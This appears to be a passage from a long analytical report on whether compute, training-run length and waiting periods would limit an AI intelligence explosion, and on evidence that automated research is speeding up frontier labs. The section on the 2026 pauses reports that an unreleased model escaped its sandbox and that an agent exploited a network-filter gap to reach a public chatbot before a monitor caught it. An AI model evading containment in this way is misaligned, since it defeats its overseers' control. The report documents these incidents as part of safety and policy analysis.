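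Davidson also argues that the implied ceilings are too low. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make all its software more efficient, so Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible and one below thirty somewhat implausible. This argument rests on intuition, but the CES formula does give odd results so far from ordinary experience. For example, with σ at 0.7 and equal weights, a company with unlimited compute and today's staff could also go only five times as fast.

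Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to frontier scale matter, such as those that use 1% of a company's compute, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If the sceptic were right, this fall should have slowed algorithmic progress, but Davidson says it has not.

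That history is weaker evidence than it looks. The relevant number is how many such experiments a leading company can run itself, and its research budget may have kept up with its training runs even if the world's supply of chips did not. The number of researchers also grew quickly, which could have hidden a slowdown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that software and compute improved together, so some apparent gains from software may have depended on growing compute. It agrees, however, that companies might avoid a compute bottleneck through better extrapolation, experiments that use less compute, or methods that need fewer experiments.

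Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. With ten times the labour, research goes 2.8 times as fast at the lower value and 3.2 times as fast at the higher one. The gap between the two speeds grows to threefold with a thousand times the labour and about fortyfold with a million times. Davidson therefore expects compute to limit the later stages of an explosion more than its beginning. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that better software will multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for the quality of algorithms) by at least 100,000 within a year, without new hardware.

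Compute can hold back an explosion even if it sets no ceiling on progress. At σ = 1, labour's share of the total contribution is 1 − γ, so extra labour adds less when compute's share, γ, is larger. Epoch AI estimated from companies' spending that γ is about two-thirds. That cuts the benefit of automating labour to a third and puts all of Epoch AI's central estimates below the threshold for an explosion. Davidson, who disagrees with Epoch AI about γ as well as σ, gives compute and labour equal weight and thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if σ is 1.

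*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates from current data that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. It roughly estimates that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though the figure has been rising. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the percentage could fall again as AI labour becomes plentiful but compute for experiments does not.

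#### Whether companies would hand over the chips

Nathan Lambert's 2025 Interconnects essay, a response to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, describes several limits on an intelligence explosion. Lambert argues that progress has been "too correlated with increased compute" to become a self-sustaining loop. He also doubts that AI will easily match the intuitions that people build up by looking through data, on which much research depends. Because chips are scarce, he thinks companies are unlikely to give AI researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth of them, and will instead spend most of their compute on fairly well-understood improvements to the next model.

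Lambert suggested watching how companies divide their compute. If research produced rapidly accelerating returns, companies would prioritize it over serving customers, so a falling share for research would be a sign that bottlenecks were limiting those returns. Anthropic, at least, doesn't show that sign, since serving customers took less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But competition could also explain heavy spending on research, so this is only weak evidence of accelerating returns.

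In a reply under the essay, a reader gives some of the numbers behind *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a company uses a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 AI researchers at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million people, and research goes about 25 times as fast. If the company started with 1,000 researchers, its labour would grow 8,000-fold. With equal weights, the CES formula then gives a speed-up of about 15 times for σ = 0.83 and 89 times for σ = 1. The scenario's figure of 25 is between the two, so even this fast-paced scenario seems to allow for a substantial compute bottleneck, roughly as strong as Davidson expects.

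#### The sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Erdil and Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, when they appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. According to Metacast's listing for the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible. They stressed the need for more hardware and for complementary innovations across the economy.

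By November 2026 Erdil's view seemed less firm. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They discussed a software intelligence explosion, which might bring something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, because he thought the evidence did not justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

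Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that, as progress accelerates. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Still, Patel reports that the two agreed on much more than expected. Erdil's 10–20% estimate also falls within the range Davidson gave when arguing against the sceptics, though Erdil and Davidson define the event differently.

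#### Testing it directly

Epoch AI has argued that researchers will learn little from further modelling of the existing data and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful innovations each group produces. Unlike the spending data, this would show the effect of changing compute while everything else stays roughly the same. Doing the same with AI agents could show whether more labour makes up for fewer or smaller experiments.

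Another proposal is to test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would amount to measuring x. Epoch AI acknowledges that very few organisations could do this, because testing a method at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier-scale run.

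## How training time and delayed runs affect the pace of progress

A company with plenty of compute still has to wait for each training run to finish before it can use the new model. If AI made the rest of AI research ten times faster but runs still took three months, that wait could take up most of AI development time, as trials and review do in drug development. Published models of AI progress suggest that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent one, largely because companies can shorten their runs. They also suggest that starting one run six weeks late would slow progress very little, and that keeping every finished model out of research for even two weeks would slow it more.

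### One extra doubling

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Davidson focuses on how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Software doubles when better methods let a company get the same performance from half the compute. Davidson's very rough estimate, which ignores retraining, is that fully automated research would need five doublings, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

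Retraining adds a second step to each round of progress. The company finds better methods, then trains a model with them, and the pace doubles only when both steps take half as long. Five doublings halve the time it takes to find better methods. The company can also halve the training time by using one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, rather than a better model with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five.

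Suppose each round of model development consists of 12 months of research and a three-month training run, which is close to Davidson's description of the industry in 2025. After five doublings, the research takes six months and the whole round takes nine, down from 15. If the company uses the sixth doubling to cut the run to a month and a half, the round takes seven and a half months, half the original time. A company that never shortened its runs could go at most five times as fast, by Amdahl's law, because every round would take at least three months.

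One extra doubling has a modest effect when progress accelerates gradually. If the first doubling takes a time T and every N doublings halve the time that the next one takes, then even infinitely many doublings take only

T / (1 − 2^(−1/N))

in total. That comes to 7.7T for N = 5 and 9.2T for N = 6, so the explosion takes about 20% longer, which is also Davidson's figure. In a very aggressive scenario, where a single doubling is enough to double the pace, retraining raises N from one to two and the total from 2T to 3.4T, or about 70% longer. Real software would reach some limit long before it doubled infinitely many times.

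The calculation assumes that a run with half the compute takes half as long. That may be wrong because, as Trammell points out, some calculations in training must wait for earlier ones. If a better method needed less computing at each step but just as many steps, the company would save money on the run but little time. Davidson accepts that retraining could then slow an explosion much more.

### Why a second model gives a threefold slowdown

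Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives much larger delays. It begins just after a company has trained the first AI that can do all AI research, using 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. From then on, methods become twice as efficient every month, about ten times as fast as in 2025. The company uses half of its training compute to find better methods and half to train the AI further. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes into research, and every discovery improves the AI immediately.

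Retraining slows progress at first because new training has to add noticeably to the 100 days already done. Effective training compute reaches only 1.6 times its original level after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100. By day 200 it is 13 times the original level in Davidson's table but 100 times in the accompanying text.

The next table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite capability, a mathematical convenience and not a forecast. For comparison, the third column applies the extra-doubling rule to the no-retraining figures.

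| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | One extra doubling | Spreadsheet, 30-day first run | Spreadsheet, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | about 10 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | about 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | about 4.3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | about 2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. The extra-doubling rule gives an increase of only 20–50% for the same values of N.

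The extra-doubling rule and the spreadsheet give different results because they assume companies shorten their runs at different times. The rule assumes that runs have been getting shorter as AI gradually took over research. The spreadsheet assumes a sudden change, in which methods already improve ten times as fast as before but the company has just finished a run of the old length.

The length of a training run matters more when methods improve quickly. If methods double in efficiency every ten months, they improve by about 26% during a 100-day run, so a model trained with a fixed recipe is only slightly out of date when it is finished. If they double every month, they become ten times as efficient during a 100-day run, but only twice as efficient during a 30-day run. A company would then have a strong reason to do shorter runs, even if each produced a smaller improvement.

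Both methods leave out things that would reduce the delay. The extra-doubling rule assumes that research stops while a model trains, although researchers can keep looking for better methods during that time. The spreadsheet lets research and training overlap. Neither method includes post-training or more efficient ways of running a model, which can make AI researchers more productive without a new base model. Davidson thinks large enough improvements of this kind could allow a very fast explosion without any retraining from scratch.

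Other omissions make the delay look too short. The spreadsheet assumes that the company can keep improving the same model, but a new network design may require starting again. Ege Erdil made a version in which every new model starts from scratch. Failed runs would also add time, as would safety testing for as long as it kept the company's own researchers from using the model.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or post-training and more efficient operation bring large gains. Ten months would still be extremely fast compared with drug development.

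### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back large runs in 2026 for safety reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

OpenAI paused training of its newest models again from September 20 to October 1, as it confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an AI agent working on a search task had found a gap in the sandbox's network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. An automatic monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI also stopped evaluating its newest models and running them with tools,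 but ChatGPT and the public API kept working.

The September pause lasted 11 days, but it probably set OpenAI's training back by more than that. 北京商报 reports that the company decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. OpenAI therefore lost at least some of the training already completed in the old run. Frontier training has since resumed without live internet access.

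In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continued. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

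Anthropic also adopted a waiting period after training, during which a new model may not be used to develop more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this experimental period will last 14 days and apply to each model that "advances the frontier." Amodei wants legislation to set a longer period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend it.

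Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but it may not postpone dangerous capabilities by a full six weeks, since the company's research continues in the meantime.

### How much delay the models predict

The day after Amodei's announcement, the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The midpoint, two and a half days, is about 6% of the delay's length.

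Waiting periods have a much larger effect relative to their length. Lifland gives the delay to two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone.

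| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | – |

Lifland gives the effects of the 60-day and 90-day periods as ranges, so the table shows the low end of each range for 60 days and the high end for 90. The 14-day figures assume that companies keep the waiting period throughout takeoff, when AI progress accelerates sharply. The figures for longer periods assume a start in January 2027 and a wait for every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

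The delay grows from one milestone to the next because the wait applies to every improvement. A 14-day wait delays full automation by roughly 14 days and superintelligence by more than 35 days. A late start to a single run, by contrast, adds its delay only once.

#### Why barring a finished model costs more than starting late

When a company starts a training run late, it can recover part of the lost time. Its researchers keep using their best existing model and continue small experiments and post-training, and the delayed run can use everything they find in the meantime.

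Suppose a company postpones a 100-day run by 42 days, and its methods improve during the delay, so it needs less compute to reach the planned level. If methods double in efficiency every ten months, the run takes 91 days and the model is 33 days late. If they double every 100 days, the run takes 75 days and the model is 17 days late. If they double every month, the run takes only 38 days, and the company finishes 20 days earlier than if it had started on time with the old methods. These hypothetical cases assume that research doesn't slow down because the new model is delayed, and that the company can apply the new methods without further large tests.

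During a waiting period, by contrast, the better AI researcher exists but the company can't use it for research. Suppose research speed is proportional to the quality of the AI doing it, and that quality would double every 100 days without a wait. Each doubling would take 109 days if all research used models that were 14 days old, and 136 days if they were 60 days old. The company would therefore lose about 9 or 36 days on every doubling.

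The losses are limited because researchers can use AI that is only slightly worse than the newest one. Gould and Bostock say this is why a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about four months. They conclude that Anthropic's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

#### How much weight these estimates can bear

All of these figures come from a model, and nobody has measured the effect of a pause on the pace of AI research. Gould and Bostock's results are consistent with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that each figure is the median of a wide range of possible outcomes.

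The estimates depend on assumptions that matter for the comparison with drugs. If AI labour is a poor substitute for experimental compute, for example, keeping the best AI researchers idle would slow progress less than estimated. If researchers can learn important things only from the largest runs, as drug developers often do from trials, postponing a run would slow progress more than estimated.

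ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), a variant of the model, explicitly represents the step from small experiments to large ones. In it, AI researchers run small experiments and test the best result at scale, where only part of the measured gain remains. Another part is lost if the measure doesn't capture what people want from the AI model. Both losses are failures of predictive validity, the first between small and large runs and the second between test scores and real usefulness.

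In this variant, the AI gets better at choosing changes that survive at scale as quickly as in the original model, because each large test shows whether it chose well. It improves only a sixth as fast at judging real usefulness, which is harder to check. The variant's forecast for AI that can outperform top experts is February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve at the faster rate. This one assumption adds 20 months, nearly five times the delay to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day waiting period. The main bottleneck in this variant is good judgment about what to measure, and large runs matter less.

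Limiting all research compute also has a much larger modelled effect than delaying one run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities, including experiments, training, data generation and AI research assistants. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this work before the cap, so the cap is a far deeper cut than postponing one final run.

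### Unused gains

A company that holds back its large training runs can still use the methods researchers discover in the meantime once it resumes them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, in response to Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss. If research continued under such a limit, companies would accumulate unused algorithmic progress. If the limit ended or a company broke it, that progress could be applied in a new run, bringing the company back close to the original trend.

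Suppose methods double in efficiency every 100 days and companies stop large runs for 200 days. The first run afterwards could be four times as efficient as the last one before the pause, without using more compute. A rival that stole the methods could get the same gain. To prevent this build-up, Larsen and colleagues would limit algorithmic progress as well as large runs.

Most ways of slowing AI build up unused resources. Moving compute away from capabilities research leaves chips that a company could later move back, and waiting periods leave finished models that are better than the ones in use. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on pretraining loss, because it would do net harm only if the faster recovery afterwards outweighed the benefit of the extra time. Companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never lift it.

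Drug candidates also accumulate while they wait for trials, but an AI company can clear its backlog much faster because it can put many of the improvements into one training run. One bad change can spoil the model, though, so after a long pause a company might need several de-risking runs before it could use everything it had learned.

Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal would build up fewer unused gains during a pause because it allows post-training to continue, which would use some of them. They also think that post-training existing pretrained models may be enough to produce an AI as good as the best human AI researchers. That AI could then probably build still more capable systems without breaking the limit. If Larsen and colleagues are right, new pretraining runs are not a bottleneck in automating AI research, although the large reinforcement learning runs used in post-training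 might still be.

### Could a rule make the late stage slow?

The length of a clinical trial depends partly on the disease and partly on law and regulation, which determine what the company must prove. AI companies, by contrast, can largely choose how long a training run lasts. They can shorten a run by using more chips, accepting a smaller model or using algorithmic gains to save time.

A waiting period would be the first part of the AI pipeline that better software could not shorten. In the earlier example, research took 12 months and training took three, so a 60-day wait would lengthen the 15-month round by about 13%. If research and training both became ten times faster, the round would take a month and a half without the wait and three and a half months with it. The actual effect would be smaller because research with older models continues during the wait, but a fixed wait matters more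 as the rest of the process speeds up.

Even so, a simple waiting period, unlike a clinical trial, uses hardly any scarce capacity, so a company can have several models waiting at once. Every model also becomes available when the time is up, so the period adds delay without the attrition that makes drug development so expensive.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also considers a stricter rule, called a freeze, which permanently bars companies from using models above a set capability level for AI research. The authors think that caps on research compute are about as good as freezes and waiting periods, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the approaches, because caps slow research immediately and limits on model use bring longer-term benefits.

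#### From a timer to a test

Some proposals would require companies to test a model during the wait, which would make the wait more like a clinical trial. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a legal minimum of ten days, possibly rising to 90, before a company may use a substantially more capable model for anything other than safety testing. The period would start when the company sent an outside auditor a hash, a short string that identifies the exact version of the model.

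The minimum wait might have to rise because some problems take longer to appear, especially in models that remember past work, carry out long tasks or act in large groups. Drug trials similarly have to last long enough for slow side effects to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one version early. The company could also keep training a model during its wait, which the proposal allows partly because unused algorithmic gains would build up if training stopped.

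A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Requiring one would add the possibility of failure. In the system described in Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), a company would have to stop development until it had satisfied outside auditors, much as a drug company has to satisfy the FDA. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats a full safety case as a goal not yet reached.

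Westover thinks this kind of approval would work badly at present because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors under pressure to keep going might approve weak arguments. Drug regulators have a clearer standard because a company can state in advance what result its Phase III trial must achieve. A safety case could still delay a model for a long time, but how long would depend on an unsettled argument about evidence, whereas annawang's proposal would at least guarantee a minimum delay.

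In June 2026, an executive order set a voluntary review period for advanced models in the United States. According to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), the government cut the period from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the change lets AI companies take part without delaying new models. The review therefore seems unlikely to limit how often they release models.

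A review that applies only before public release may have even less effect on research, because a company could use the model to develop the next one in the meantime. Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, points out that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew about it. By contrast, the FDA's 30-day review of a new drug comes before the first person takes it.

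## Whether automated research has already sped up frontier models

Frontier models seem to have begun improving faster. At Anthropic, where the public evidence is best, models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and AI seems to be responsible for a large part of the change. If large training runs were the binding constraint on AI progress, automating the work that leads up to them should have had little effect on that pace, just as cheaper discovery tools did little to increase the number of new drugs.

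This is evidence against large runs being a hard limit, but it is weakened because AI companies were also buying far more chips. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at about ninety times its 2023 rate. Similarly, a drug company that halved its laboratory costs and doubled the number of trials it paid for would probably win more approvals, but trials could still be its bottleneck. No company has run a clean test, which would hold the capacity for large runs fixed while AI took over everything else.

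### OpenAI's loss record

The 13 pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 all come from the same sample of its own code, which the company had kept out of the models' training. The loss, also called log-perplexity, depends on how much probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate." Repeating this for n tokens gives

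L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a new model typically gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards. At these rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years.

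Part of the break may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small. The same article raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.50 per token, and a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. An equally good model would then have a loss of 0.56, which would hide most of three years' progress at the earlier rate. Correcting for this would make the early line steeper and the acceleration smaller, but it wouldn't explain why the loss has fallen so fast since February.

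The choice of test text also matters, because a model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better even if it were no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous things pretraining teams still have to work out. Kaplan responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but the two companies' curves are hard to compare because their tokenizers and data differ.

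Broader measures of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use several output tokens. Loss scores one prediction at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't imply a similar acceleration in capabilities.

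#### A backlog of human research

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information can explain most of the break without any help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use spare compute to scale up quickly. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, which would fit into the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

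If gw is right, OpenAI's loss record is evidence for a late bottleneck, because researchers kept finding improvements that the company could not use until its large runs worked again. In that case, the average fall in loss over all four years, roughly 0.05 a year, would be a better guide to the underlying pace of research than either of the two lines.

### Separating the explanations

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute in place of dates. If the newer models fell on the same curve as the older ones, larger runs would explain the improvement. If they did better than that curve, better data or algorithms must have helped.

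Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and algorithms by training old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data. They used public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. They compared models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, which is not a fair comparison between models with different training data. Better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so a recipe did not need a particular dataset to be useful.

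These proportions may differ at the frontier. Patel and Han think that small models gain more from careful data filtering because they have less capacity. They also point out that much research on model design made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into the available memory. The benefit of such research is mostly missed in small experiments, because the problems it solves hardly arise at that size.

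Neither comparison would show whether people or AI systems had found the improvements. A company could find out by recording who or what found each one and comparing similar teams with and without AI help. Gains from data and automation may also overlap. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and seeing which did best. Davidson has called on AI companies to publish more of their data on algorithmic progress, which would help settle how much of that progress depends on scale.

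### Getting more out of each experiment

There is more direct evidence that AI has become good at choosing experiments, at least small ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight AI research tasks, including choosing pretraining data, pretraining language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test described an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every AI tested, coded and ran it on one H100 and reported the results. The AI then chose the next experiment, and this continued until it had used 40 hours of chip time or five days had passed.

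Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. An AI that needed 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

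In the economists' production function, this skill multiplies compute, not labour. A company that learns 2.3 times as much per chip-hour of experiments is in the same position as one with 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. It could therefore do research faster even if σ were zero, in which case hiring more people to code experiments would add nothing.

More thinking may also replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer while its experiments ran. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently (95% range 0.86 to 2.18), and total cost rose 53%. The range includes 1, so the gain could be due to chance. Still, varying the amount of AI thinking while holding the chips fixed is a small version of the experiment that would measure σ directly.

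Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results hasn't accelerated in the same way. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear break. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, so this may partly reflect the tasks.

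The models did worse when they had to decide what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, and Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck, while the strongest human researchers measured the noise first and ignored any improvement smaller than that. This weakness could be expensive near frontier scale, where a company can't afford many repeats.

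The benchmark doesn't test whether a discovery still helps at larger scale. GPT-4.5's final run used about 180 million H100-hours by the central estimate, more than four million times as many as one *TasteVal* attempt. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered only a 10,000-fold gap in compute. *TasteVal* tasks are also designed to give quick feedback, so they reward learning from one experiment after another, which is harder when each experiment takes weeks. Although the score of 2.3 is good evidence about small research budgets, it is therefore weak evidence about large ones.

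### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main source on how much AI is speeding up research inside a leading company. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to the summary of the results in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

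The finding about bottlenecks is the most relevant to the comparison with drugs, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Most of the public case relies on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate AI's contribution to the acceleration for the AI Futures Project. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such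 a speed-up by November. They now forecast automated research much sooner than they did then, but their 1.7 figure is derived from METR's estimate and is not a second measurement.

#### Sceptical readings

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% figure attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and finds that accounting for the growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%.

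Suppose, using invented numbers, that software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. If research compute has kept to its old trend, labour must have become 5.3 times as productive. If research compute has reached three times its old trend, labour only needs to have become 2.2 times as productive, and the extra compute accounts for slightly more than half of the acceleration. Some of that compute would still be an indirect result of automation, because faster researchers made it worth buying.

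Another possibility is that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has continued into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If both speedups were one-time gains from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's is poor evidence of automated research.

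Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to several changes around the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for running models. The exception was a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. That result fits nostalgebraist's account, since developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. But it doesn't explain why METR, having seen the redacted evidence, still thought AI was the main cause at Anthropic.

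The size of Anthropic's acceleration also depends on how the trend line is fitted. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. Mythos is in a larger size class than Opus, so the jump may have come from a bigger training run. However, METR's data on unreleased models count against a jump with no change in pace afterwards.

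### What a doubling would rule out

If AI has doubled the pace of capability progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times.

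Researchers also need experiments to improve algorithms. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

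The table applies the same kind of calculation to other values of σ. It shows how much faster research would go with 12 times the labour, equal weights and no extra research compute, along with the ceiling for unlimited labour.

| σ | Speed with 12 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 3.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.5 | none |

If AI is making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, a σ of 0.7 or 0.83 fits well and a σ of zero doesn't fit at all. But a σ of 0.7, which sceptics take from manufacturing, limits the speed-up to five times. The speed-up so far is therefore compatible with both a large further acceleration and a compute bottleneck that companies will soon reach.

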